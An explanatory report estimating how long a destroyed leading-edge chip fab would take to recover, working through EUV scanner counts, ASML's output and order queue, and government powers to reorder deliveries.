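# How long it would take to re-equip a destroyed leading-edge chip fab

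## What a leading-edge fab contains and what recovery time means

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that turns blank silicon discs (wafers) into chips. A leading-edge fab makes the most advanced chips of its day and relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Recovery time is how long such a fab would take to resume production after someone deliberately destroyed its equipment. It affects how much harm sabotage could do and whether the prospect of that harm would deter anyone, a question that comes up most often about Taiwan. Estimates depend on a few definitions that people who quote them often leave out.

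### How a wafer becomes chips

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, up to 100 in a modern design, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The fab builds the layers one at a time by repeating much the same loop, which ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, divides into seven steps. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a master copy, the mask. Baking and developing fix the pattern, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material, and a beam of ions may then adjust the electrical properties of the silicon. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist and the wafer goes back for its next layer. Along the way, optical and electron-beam instruments check that the features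 have the right width and line up with the layer below. This alignment, called overlay, must be accurate to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

Each step has its own machines and mostly its own makers. For instance, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists Lam Research and SEMES among the suppliers of etching systems. A fab that got back all its scanners and none of its etchers could print patterns but not etch them into the wafer.

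Wafer fabrication repeats this loop dozens of times, which takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 industry figures quoted in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026). Other sources give figures of up to six months, partly because some count later steps. The trade association ECIA, for example, includes assembly and testing, which happen after the wafer leaves the fab.

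The reference case for this estimate is a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month. (A wafer start is one wafer entering production, and the industry measures capacity in wafer starts per month.) Because each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to finish, the building normally holds about 320,000 to 460,000 unfinished wafers. If the fab lost all of them, the first finished wafers would be more than three months away even if every machine were working again the next day.

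### The scanners

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors, where older machines use lenses. According to VerWey (2024), *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a scanner has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, weighs about 180 tonnes, and ships in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

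The reason for all this trouble is the wavelength, 13.5 nm. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a scanner can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ is a factor that covers everything else engineers can optimise. ASML sells two generations of EUV scanner, Low-NA with an aperture of 0.33 and High-NA with an aperture of 0.55. With k₁ at about 0.32, the formula gives resolutions of 13 nm for Low-NA and 8 nm for High-NA, matching those in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

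Immersion DUV scanners, the older kind, use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. At the same k₁, their smallest feature is about 3.5 times as large as a Low-NA machine's. They still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, because most layers do not need the finest detail. For the layers that do, a fab without EUV has to build up the pattern through several rounds of exposure and etching. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm-generation chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

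An EUV layer is one patterning step done on a wafer with an EUV scanner. The reference fab has 20 EUV layers per wafer and starts 100,000 wafers a month, so its 30 or so EUV scanners make two million exposures a month.

Nearly all of those 30 would be Low-NA today, because High-NA has only just reached volume production. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses High-NA for some layers in a subset of its Panther Lake processors, a year ahead of the date in ASML's annual report. Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* gives a start date of 2028 for Samsung and SK Hynix and 2030 for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia. A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, twice the price of a Low-NA one.

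### Why only ASML makes them

EUV took about 30 years to develop. In VerWey's account, American national laboratories did much of the early work, and an Intel-led consortium paid for it from 1997. The US government barred the consortium from licensing its results to Japanese toolmakers but let ASML join in 1999. After costs had climbed far past early expectations, Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving only ASML. In 2001 buyers had heard that a machine would cost $15 million to $20 million, but the first preproduction system cost $120 million in 2010. ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 three customers bought stakes in it to keep the work going. Intel invested $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC invested $1 billion each. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

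A fab that lost its older, deep-ultraviolet scanners could buy replacements from more than one supplier, because Nikon and Canon still make them. For EUV, the only visible challenger to ASML is China. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) relays a Reuters report of a prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but had not produced working chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Specialists consulted in October for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. Even if the prototype produces chips by 2028 or 2030, a commercial supply of scanners would still be a long way off, so an estimate made now should assume that every replacement EUV scanner comes from ASML.

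### Build time, order lead time and delivery rate

Discussions of replacement often confuse three quantities. Build time is the time from the start of a machine's assembly to its shipment. Order lead time is the time from order to delivery, including time in the queue. Delivery rate is the number of machines the manufacturer ships each year.

A machine's order lead time can be much longer than its build time. Suppose a maker has 30 assembly bays and a build time of 26 weeks, during which each machine occupies one bay. Each bay turns out two machines a year, so the delivery rate is 60 a year, or five a month. If customers have already ordered 120 machines that the maker has yet to deliver, a new buyer has an order lead time of two years for its first machine, four times the build time.

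Suppose the buyer owns a destroyed fab and needs 30 machines. If the owner joins the queue and then takes the maker's whole output, the machines arrive between month 24 and month 30. The 26-week build time is too short an estimate, and multiplying it by 30 machines gives 15 years, which is far too long.

If every other customer gives up its place in the queue, the first machine arrives within days, because some bay always holds one that is nearly finished. At five machines a month, the thirtieth arrives after six months, and replacing 150 takes 30 months even with that priority. A shorter build time would reduce the wait only by letting each bay finish more machines a year.

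The order lead time thus depends partly on who gets served first, which contracts and governments can change. The delivery rate is harder to change. Both are current issues for ASML. *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported in October that customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

### Recovery of what, and by when

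After the machines arrive, engineers install them and carry out qualification, the tests that show that each tool, and then the whole process, makes chips to specification. The ramp follows, when output and yield rise from the first wafers to full capacity. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. When it is low, the number of wafers started can overstate the recovery. For example, a fab starting 100,000 wafers a month at 40% yield makes the same number of working chips as one starting 50,000 at 80%.

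So there is no single moment at which a fab has recovered, and an estimate has to say which milestone it means. Three are useful:

- **First good wafers**: the first wafers started after the loss come out with chips that meet specification.
- **Half capacity**: the fab sustains half its former wafer starts, at something close to its former yield.
- **Full capacity**: the fab is back to its former wafer starts and yield.

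The words "after the loss" in the first of these matter because a partly damaged fab may be able to finish wafers that were already in progress, which is little evidence that the line works again. Recovery time should also be measured from the loss itself, because starting when the owner signs the orders or when the site is clear for work can leave out months.

"It would take three years" could mean first good wafers after 36 months, with full capacity some years later, or full capacity after 36 months, with the first chips long before. Even if two fabs of the reference size both reach full capacity in exactly three years, they can lose very different amounts of output. A fab that makes nothing for 12 months and then runs at half capacity until the end loses 2.4 million wafers. One that makes nothing until month 36 loses 3.6 million, or 50% more. For an analyst who cares about chip supply,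 the date of half capacity may be more useful than the date of full capacity.

### Four levels of loss

Recovery time also depends on what was lost. Damage falls roughly into four levels, and the longest wait is different at each.

The mildest damage is contamination and misalignment. Every tool survives, but the fab no longer meets its standards, which are extreme. ASML describes clean rooms that allow at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger, while a clean modern hospital has about 10,000. Staff have to clean the fab and recalibrate and requalify its tools, and they may have to scrap wafers in progress, but nobody has to wait for a new machine.

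The time needed to fix repairable tools depends on the supply of spare parts and of people who can fit them. Toolmakers already provide this service routinely. ASML took in €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines in customers' fabs, according to Tom's Hardware. But a service organisation sized for ordinary wear would need extra capacity if dozens of machines in one place needed repair at once.

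If the tools are beyond repair but the building is intact, the owner has to buy replacements, so order queues and delivery rates fully apply. The clean room and the power, water and gas supplies are still in place for the new machines.

If the building is also destroyed, whether construction lengthens the recovery depends on what else the owner is waiting for. SIA (2022), the American semiconductor trade association, puts the average time to build a new fab at 18 to 24 months. In the invented example, an owner at the back of the queue gets the first machine in month 24, so a building that takes 24 months adds no delay if work starts at once. An owner with absolute priority would have 30 machines after six months but no building to install them in. Planners call the chain of dependent steps that takes longest the critical path, and only a delay on that path moves the final date. Adding up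 the waits for machines, building and installation as though each had to finish before the next began will usually overestimate the recovery time.

A real loss would probably leave some scanners destroyed, some repairable and some only dirty, so the damage has to be assessed machine by machine.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate starts from the number of EUV scanners lost, about 30 for the reference fab and an assumed 150 for a larger case that spans several fabs. The next step is to estimate how fast ASML could deliver replacements and what would limit efforts to speed that up. Some of the lost capacity might return without new scanners, which would reduce the number needed. Etchers, deposition tools and other equipment have their own lead times, and one of those could be longer than the wait for EUV scanners. Construction, installation and qualification follow, overlapping where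 they can. Past fab shutdowns caused by fires and earthquakes provide a check on the result. The last step is to date each milestone, calculate the output lost in the meantime, and consider what the recovery time and lost output imply for deterrence.

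## Counting the EUV scanners a fab needs

Chipmakers rarely publish how many EUV scanners a fab holds, so an outsider has to work the number out from the fab's output. The formula is:

scanners = (wafer starts per month × EUV layers) ÷ (throughput × hours per month × effective use)

The number of EUV scanners a fab needs is the number of EUV exposures it makes in a month divided by the number one scanner can make. The fab's monthly exposures are its wafer starts multiplied by the number of EUV layers on each wafer. Wafer starts come from company announcements or analysts' estimates. The number of layers depends on the manufacturing process, and a pattern printed in two passes (double patterning) counts as two layers because it occupies a scanner twice. One scanner's monthly exposures are the 730 hours in an average month multiplied by its throughput in wafers per hour, which comes from ASML's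 specifications, and by its effective use, the share of its theoretical monthly exposures that becomes production. Effective use is the hardest number to find, and halving it doubles the number of scanners needed.

### Effective use and the 45,000-wafer rule

Most outside estimates go back to a rule of thumb from ASML. Shilov (2019), in *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019*, gives it as one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafer starts a month. People usually quote it as a 2018 figure, but its origin is unclear. Shilov credits ASML without naming a document. The rule is not in the results slides of ASML (2019) from the week before, or in van den Brink (2018), *Industry Roadmap and Technology Strategy*, a talk that ASML's technology chief gave to investors in November 2018.

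The older rule is at least in line with ASML's own later planning figures, which give nearly the same ratio. *EUV Products and Business Opportunity* (Fouquet, 2021), by the then head of ASML's EUV business, describes a model logic fab (one that makes processors) with 45,000 wafer starts a month, 10 to 20 EUV exposures per wafer and 9 to 18 scanners. That works out to 50,000 monthly wafer starts per scanner per layer.

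The rule implies an effective use of 49%. The scanner of the day was the NXE:3400B, which had a throughput of 125 wafers an hour according to both the 2018 talk and the 2019 slides. Running non-stop at that speed, it would expose 125 × 730, or about 91,000, wafers a month, compared with 45,000 under the rule.

That figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumed scanner and its speed. Shilov rates the same machine at 155 wafers an hour, its speed after an upgrade, which would make effective use 40%. Fouquet's model assumes a newer scanner, the NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour. For that machine, 50,000 exposures a month is 43% of theoretical capacity.

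Downtime explains only part of the gap between a scanner's rated and actual output. ASML's *Earnings growth continues, driven by strong sales across full product portfolio* (2018) reported that some new NXE:3400B scanners were available for work well over 85% of the time across four weeks. The rest of the gap comes from wafers that need more light than the rating assumes, and from time spent processing test wafers, reprinting faulty ones, or waiting for other tools to send the next batch.

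Records from working scanners suggest that half is, if anything, too high. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports ASML's own data. The best NXE:3600D averaged just over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or about 76% of its rated output, but few machines came near that over a year. In 2022, 51 scanners exposed more than half a million wafers each. That threshold is about 42,000 wafers a month, or 36% of the NXE:3600D's rated output. ASML had shipped 127 scanners of the current types before the year began, so most of them did not reach even 36%, although some were older and slower models.

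The fleet exposed about 52 million wafers that year, or 34,000 a month for each of those 127 machines, though 54 more arrived during the year. This average somewhat understates output per scanner at a fab running at full volume, since some of the scanners were in research centres or in fabs that were still ramping. Still, 40% to 50% seems a reasonable range for a busy fab, and a much higher figure would need evidence.

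### Throughput and dose

ASML's current Low-NA scanner is the NXE:3800E. ASML's annual report for 2025 gives its speed as 230 wafers an hour in the interview with the chief executive and 220 in the product section. ASML describes 220 as the full specification, 37% above the NXE:3600D. Most people quote 230, and using one figure instead of the other changes the number of scanners the reference fab needs by only one.

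According to Maas and colleagues, the scanner's rated throughput assumes 96 full fields per wafer (a field is the rectangle the scanner prints in one exposure), a light dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. In production, tin slowly dirties that mirror.

Dose is the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of photoresist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion DUV scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. With few photons, chance variation in where they land can roughen a line or close up a hole. The usual remedy is a higher dose, which takes longer to deliver.

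Fouquet lists an older scanner, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and 135 at a dose of 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 units of dose add 5.5 seconds, so about 10 seconds per wafer go to steps that don't depend on dose, such as moving and aligning the wafer. If the NXE:3800E divides its time in the same proportions, it would process about 176 wafers an hour at a dose of 45 and 142 at a dose of 60. Those proportions are an assumption, since its stages are faster too. Chipmakers rarely disclose their doses, so an outsider can't tell which of these speeds is closest to a given fab's.

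Pellicles, the thin membranes that keep particles off the mask, slow the scanners further. An EUV mask is a mirror, so light crosses the pellicle twice. A pellicle that transmits 90% of the light per pass, roughly the level in the roadmap that Maas and colleagues show, therefore passes only 81% in total.

### EUV layers per wafer

Chipmakers first used EUV where it simplified manufacturing the most. Jones (2018), of the consultancy IC Knowledge, described an early 7 nm process that used it only for contacts and vias, the vertical connections between layers. The next version also used it for the finest metal wiring. Each generation since has needed EUV for more layers.

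Most published counts of EUV layers are outside estimates. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026) gives 10 to 14 layers for TSMC's 5 nm process, about 15 for Samsung's 4 nm, and more than 20 for 3 nm. *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), from the same website, gives roughly 25 for TSMC's original 3 nm process, citing the chip-analysis site WikiChip. It gives about 19 for the cheaper version that followed, which has fewer partly because TSMC replaced three double-patterned steps with single exposures. Its estimate for 2 nm is 20 to 22.

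Two processes both called "3 nm" differ by about six EUV layers, almost a third of the smaller count. The reference fab's 20 layers suit the cheaper 3 nm process or a 2 nm process, but would be too few for the original 3 nm process.

Memory chips need far fewer EUV exposures than leading-edge logic chips. At its 2024 investor day, ASML estimated that DRAM, the working memory in computers, would need 5 EUV exposures in 2025 and 7 to 10 in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*).

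### The reference fab

The reference fab has to make 2 million wafer exposures a month. A scanner that processes 230 wafers an hour and runs for half of the 730 hours in a month makes 230 × 730 × 0.5, or about 84,000 exposures, so the fab needs 24 scanners.

Slower exposure raises that number to 32 scanners at a dose of 45 and 39 at a dose of 60. Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The 50% comes from a rule about production wafers and may already include some allowance for slow exposure, in which case cutting the speed as well counts part of the loss twice.

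Fouquet's model fab provides a separate check. In it, a scanner rated at 160 wafers an hour makes 50,000 exposures a month, so a scanner rated at 220 would make about 69,000 if output rises in proportion. At that rate, 2 million exposures a month would take just over 29 scanners, so the fab would need 30.

The reference case therefore uses 30 scanners, each making about 67,000 exposures a month, or 40% of the theoretical output at 230 wafers an hour. The plausible range is 24 to 39 scanners, and this uncertainty affects every step that depends on the count. The larger case of 150 scanners is equivalent to five such fabs, with 500,000 wafer starts a month in total.

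This is the number of new scanners needed to restore the fab's output, which can differ from the number destroyed. A fab equipped entirely with NXE:3600Ds would have had about 40 scanners, at Fouquet's 50,000 exposures each, but 30 NXE:3800Es would replace them. An analyst with a list of the lost scanners should convert it into exposures before working out how many to order. The list should also record which older machines had been upgraded, since ASML sells kits that raise throughput.

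High-NA scanners have to be counted separately because the number of Low-NA scanners each one replaces depends on the layer. ASML rates its High-NA EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour, slower than its Low-NA NXE:3800E. But on a layer that needs two Low-NA exposures, the NXE:3800E effectively finishes only 115 wafers an hour. If both scanners lose the same share of their time, one High-NA scanner does the work of about one and a half Low-NA scanners on such a layer, but only about three-quarters of one on a layer that needs a single Low-NA exposure.

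### Memory fabs and small fabs

The table applies the formula to other fabs, using the NXE:3800E at 230 wafers an hour and rounding up to whole machines.

| Fab | Wafer starts per month | EUV layers | Scanners at 50% use | Scanners at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab | 100,000 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Logic, 5 nm | 100,000 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Logic, original 3 nm | 100,000 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
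| DRAM, 2025 | 100,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| DRAM, 2030 (upper estimate) | 100,000 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Small logic fab | 20,000 | 20 | 5 | 6 |

A DRAM fab with the same wafer starts as the reference fab needs about a quarter as many EUV scanners today, and perhaps half as many by 2030. It still needs a full set of other tools for 100,000 wafers a month, so EUV scanners are less likely to limit how fast it recovers.

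Rounding to whole scanners matters more in a small fab. Fouquet's model memory fab has two scanners for a single EUV layer on 100,000 wafers, though scaling from the model's busier cases would give only about one and a half. A small fab also regains capacity in large steps. In a fab with six scanners, each provides a sixth of the EUV capacity, so three working machines would be enough to restore half of it.

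### Where estimates go wrong

The simplest mistake is to assume that scanners run at their rated speed. At 230 wafers an hour around the clock, the reference fab would need only 12 scanners. If the maker delivered five a month, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 12 would take less than three months to arrive and 30 would take six.

Allowing only for maintenance does not fix this. *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* assumes about 7,000 productive hours a year, or 80% of the calendar, at an average of 200 wafers an hour. That gives 1.4 million exposures per scanner per year, or about 3,800 a day. The best NXE:3600D in the data from Maas and colleagues made about 2,900 a day in its best week. Newer machines are faster, but an average scanner is unlikely to exceed that rate by 30% all year. With 7,000 hours a year at 230 wafers an hour, the reference fab would need 15 scanners, half the number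 adopted here.

The 45,000-wafer rule, by contrast, now overestimates the count, because scanners have sped up since 2018. It gives 45 scanners for the reference fab. Live in the Future suggests raising the figure to 55,000 or 60,000, which gives 34 to 37 scanners. Raising it in proportion to rated speed, which has gone from 125 to 230 wafers an hour, gives about 83,000 wafers and 25 scanners. Any updated rule will also go out of date, because ASML is working on a Low-NA scanner with a throughput of at least 330 wafers an hour for the start of the next decade, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

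Using an old layer count makes the estimate too low. Assuming 12 layers, which is about right for 5 nm, gives 15 scanners for a 2 nm fab, while the same method with 20 layers gives 24. Errors can also cancel out. Using 12 layers with the original 45,000-wafer rule gives 27 scanners, which is close to 30 only by coincidence, so the inputs behind an estimate are worth checking even when the total looks right.

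## Estimating how fast ASML could deliver replacements

At its current rate, ASML would take five or six months to ship 30 scanners and more than two years to ship 150. The fab owner's actual wait would depend on how fast ASML's output grows and how much of it other chipmakers have already bought.

### Output and plans

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025. Forty-four were Low-NA machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The other four, listed in ASML's annual report, were High-NA machines for customers' research sites.

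During 2026, ASML repeatedly raised its production plans for later years. In April its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected to ship 60 Low-NA scanners in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026). By July ASML (2026) was planning around 65 for 2026 and 30% more for 2027, and looking into another 30% for 2028. In October Dassen said even this output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

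| Year | Low-NA scanners | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected for the full year |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned, nearly all sold |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under study, many already ordered |

The 2026 figure looks safe, since ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter, a pace of 68 a year. The 2028 figure is a target, and I would be wary of extrapolating the recent growth rate any further. Output is rising by almost half this year partly because ASML had prepared spare capacity. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) describes how the company could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid-era boom, and then built up capacity to switch on when needed. It has now switched on most of that capacity. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to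 Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but its first phase will not open until 2029.

Some published growth rates mix the two scanner generations. RTÉ calls 60 machines a 25% rise on 2025, but that compares them with all 48 EUV scanners. Compared with the 44 Low-NA machines, the rise is 36%. The distinction matters more for a fab that has lost High-NA scanners, because ASML expects to deliver only four or five of those in 2026. Replacing three would take ASML's entire High-NA output for at least seven months.

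### How ASML is shortening the build time

A few quarters before July 2026, ASML took about 22 weeks to build an EUV scanner. It is working to cut that to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

Most of the time saved seems to come from testing. Dassen told reporters that testing makes up a large part of the factory's work and that ASML was discussing with customers which tests it could cut without lowering quality, according to *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen* on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. ASML is also clearing prototypes and research machines out of its cabins, the enclosed bays where it assembles and tests scanners. This frees bays for production but doesn't shorten the build time of each machine.

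The 16 weeks start when a machine enters ASML's clean rooms, after suppliers have made its parts. Some parts, above all the Zeiss mirrors, take far longer to make than the scanner takes to assemble, so a scanner whose parts had not yet been made would take more than 16 weeks to deliver.

### How many scanners are in assembly

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, links the number of things inside a process to how fast they come out and how long each one stays. For scanners it reads:

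machines in assembly = machines shipped per year × build time in years

At 65 machines a year and a build time of 22 weeks, ASML would have about 27 scanners in assembly at any moment (65 × 22 ÷ 52). At 15 or 16 weeks, it would have 19 or 20. The true number in late 2026 is probably in between, since the build time is still falling. Little's law holds for averages over a steady period, so these figures are only approximate while output is growing.

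Nearly all of these machines already have buyers. In an interview published with its July results, ASML (2026) said it was close to having all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. Reuters reported that by September, ASML's Low-NA machines were nearly sold out through 2027.

If ASML sent every machine it finished to the reference fab, it would ship all 30 scanners in 24 weeks, or five and a half months. At a build time of 22 weeks, the 27 scanners in assembly would all ship within 22 weeks, and the last three would follow about two weeks later. Dividing 30 by the yearly output of 65 gives the same total. The 27 scanners are the next five months of that output, so adding them to it would count them twice.

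The law can also be used to check ASML's plans. If 27 or 28 cabins can produce 65 scanners a year at 22 weeks each, they could produce about 92 at 15.5 weeks, enough for the 85 planned for 2027. The 110 under study for 2028 would need about 33 cabins, and the five or so extra could plausibly be ones freed by the research machines ASML is moving out. This is consistent with the transcript in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), in which Christophe Fouquet, now ASML's chief executive, told analysts in July that both increases fit into clean rooms ASML already has. The further dozen scanners would raise the number of cabins to 36, and the calculation can't show whether ASML has room for that many.

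### The queue for a new buyer

Little's law also applies to the order book, counting the machines ahead in the queue instead of those in assembly. If ASML has sold all 85 machines for 2027 and, say, half of the 110 for 2028, a buyer who orders at the end of 2026 has 140 machines ahead of it and waits 18 months, until the middle of 2028, for its first delivery.

The one-half figure is a guess, because Dassen declined in July to say how much of ASML's 2028 output customers had already ordered, and ASML has taken more orders for that year since then. But the result is in line with the typical delivery time for chipmaking equipment of 18 months to two years given in The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). TNW says only that an EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive.

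ASML is holding off on taking orders for delivery in 2029 and 2030 while it assesses how ready its customers are and how much it can make. Dassen said the company did not want to fill those years with early orders and then have to tell a later customer that it was sold out.

The owner of a destroyed fab needs 30 machines that nobody planned for, so it may wait longer than a chipmaker that planned its fab years ahead. An industry official quoted in The Korea Times doubted that orders placed now would face delays long enough to count as a bottleneck, because ASML is expanding, but that may hold only for planned fabs.

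### The delivery formula

The time to deliver a full set of replacements is:

delivery time = scanners lost ÷ (yearly output × share of output given to the victim)

If ASML sent its entire 2026 output of 65 scanners a year to the reference fab, replacing the fab's 30 scanners would take five and a half months. With a quarter of the output planned for 2027, the fab's owner would get about 21 scanners a year, and replacing all 30 would take 17 months. Replacing the 150 scanners in the larger case would take 21 months if the entire 2027 output went to the chipmaker or chipmakers that lost them.

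These figures assume constant output, so they overstate long waits while ASML is growing. The table gives the number of months until the last delivery if the loss happens at the start of 2027 and ASML ships 85 machines that year and 110 each year after that.

| Share given to the victim | 30 scanners | 150 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 months | 19 months |
| Half | 8 months | 35 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 68 months |
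| A tenth | 35 months | 166 months |

The victims' share of ASML's output affects the wait far more than growth in that output does. Allowing for growth cuts the 17-month wait for 30 scanners by one month, and doubling the share to a half cuts it by another eight. For 150 scanners, a share of a quarter means a wait of more than five and a half years. An estimate of recovery in two or three years in the larger case therefore depends on the assumption, often unstated, that the victims would get at least half of ASML's output.

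Newer machines would shorten the wait a little. ASML plans to introduce the NXE:3800F, which processes 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, in small numbers in 2027 and larger numbers from 2028. At the same effective use, 27 of them would match the output of the reference fab's 30.

The formula gives the date of the last delivery, but the machines would arrive steadily before then. If deliveries ran at a quarter of 2027 output, the fab would have received half its scanners after eight or nine months, though engineers would still have to install and qualify them.

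### What the victim already has on order

The easiest scanners to redirect are the ones the destroyed fab's owner already has on order for its next fabs. A large chipmaker always has some on order, and it can ask ASML to send them to the destroyed fab instead without needing a competitor's agreement.

It is hard to know how many machines a given customer has on order, because neither ASML nor its customers publish the order book by buyer. Regional sales give a rough idea. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 and South Korea for 31%, according to Tom's Hardware. Those shares measure the value of all lithography systems, including older kinds, and Taiwan has more than one chipmaker. Still, if one Taiwanese company held 32% of the EUV machines due in 2027, it would receive 27 that year and could re-equip the reference fab in about 13 months. A 25% share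 therefore seems a fair starting assumption for a very large customer, though it would be much too high for a small one.

If the company sends machines it had ordered for a new fab to the destroyed fab instead, the destroyed fab recovers sooner but the new one opens later. The switch doesn't shorten the shortfall in the company's total output or add to the world's chip supply unless the destroyed fab can use the machines sooner than the new one could, for instance because the new one is not finished.

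### Whether other chipmakers would give up places

To get more than its own share, the victim needs machines that ASML has promised to other customers. ASML now demands down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, so a buyer who gave up a machine would want at least that money back.

The down payment is probably the smaller part of the cost. In the reference case, one scanner makes 67,000 exposures a month, enough for about 3,350 wafer starts at 20 layers each, or 40,000 starts a year. If a finished wafer sells for $20,000, receiving one scanner a year late could cost a chipmaker $800 million in sales, four times the price of the machine. This applies only where EUV scanners limit the fab's output, as they do for many customers or are expected to. Dassen told Reuters that the tone of one recent conversation with a major customer was "Can you give me more?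 Can you give it to me fast?" Chipmakers expect their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028, Fouquet said in the October interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026).

The destruction of a large fab would make chips scarcer and more expensive, so competitors' places in ASML's queue would become more valuable just when the victim asked for them. The victim could offer compensation, but a scanner would earn the victim no more than it would earn a competitor unless the victim's wafers sold for more.

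Some chipmakers might still have good reasons to accept later scanner deliveries. Makers of the memory that sits beside AI processors sell less of it when nobody can make the processors, so they might prefer a working logic fab to a few extra scanners of their own. A customer whose building is behind schedule also loses little by accepting a later delivery. In Korea, SK hynix wants to start production at its first fab in Yongin in October 2027, while Samsung plans to open its own there in 2029. Scanners for Samsung's fab would be much easier to postpone.

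### ASML's own discretion

ASML decides the order in which it serves customers, within the contracts it has signed. It has little freedom for 2027, more for 2028 and the most from 2029, for which it had accepted no orders by October 2026. The share of ASML's output that a chipmaker could get after losing a fab would therefore probably rise with time.

The worst case for the reference fab is that its owner has no scanners on order and no competitor will help. Even then, ASML could offer the owner the dozen or so extra machines it is considering for 2028, if it manages to build them and has not already sold them. The other 18 would take ASML's entire output for the first two months of 2029. If the fab were destroyed at the start of 2027, the last scanner would ship about 26 months later. This assumes ASML would put the owner ahead of all other customers in 2029, and those who have been waiting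 to order for that year would object.

ASML's handling of orders for 2029 and 2030 suggests that it would rather spread a shortage across its customers than favour one. It will want to sell to all of them again. But a catastrophe is different from an ordinary shortage, and governments would press ASML from the first day.

### Government powers to reorder the queue

The strongest power of this kind is Title I of the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put orders needed for national defence ahead of all others. Under the regulations that carry it out (15 CFR Part 700), a company must fill an order rated DO before its unrated ones, and an order rated DX before both. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include help with another country's critical infrastructure, so a rated order for a fab in an allied country is conceivable.

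But ASML assembles its EUV scanners in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and American rated orders do not bind a Dutch factory. They could bind ASML's American suppliers and its American operations, including the San Diego plant that works on light sources. The US government could influence which machines get parts first and press American chipmakers to give up their places, but it would need Dutch cooperation to change the sequence in which finished scanners ship. Title I also lapses unless Congress renews it, so an estimate should rely on it only if it is in force.

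The EU's power is narrower. Under the EU Chips Act, Regulation 2023/1781, the Council can declare a crisis stage when chip shortages seriously threaten critical sectors in the EU. Article 26 then lets the European Commission require certain chip factories in the EU to accept priority-rated orders and fill them ahead of other contracts. The rule covers factories with a special status under the act and companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. Article 26 aims to supply European users with chips, and nothing in it clearly allows the Commission to tell a toolmaker to send its machines to a fab in Asia.

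The Dutch government may have the more useful law, the Cold War-era Goods Availability Act, which lets the economy minister give orders to companies to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The minister used it against the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025, because the government feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner would move production and knowledge abroad, and suspended the order that November. Nobody has tested whether the act could make ASML give priority to a foreign customer, and a court might well find that it protects only supply to the Netherlands.

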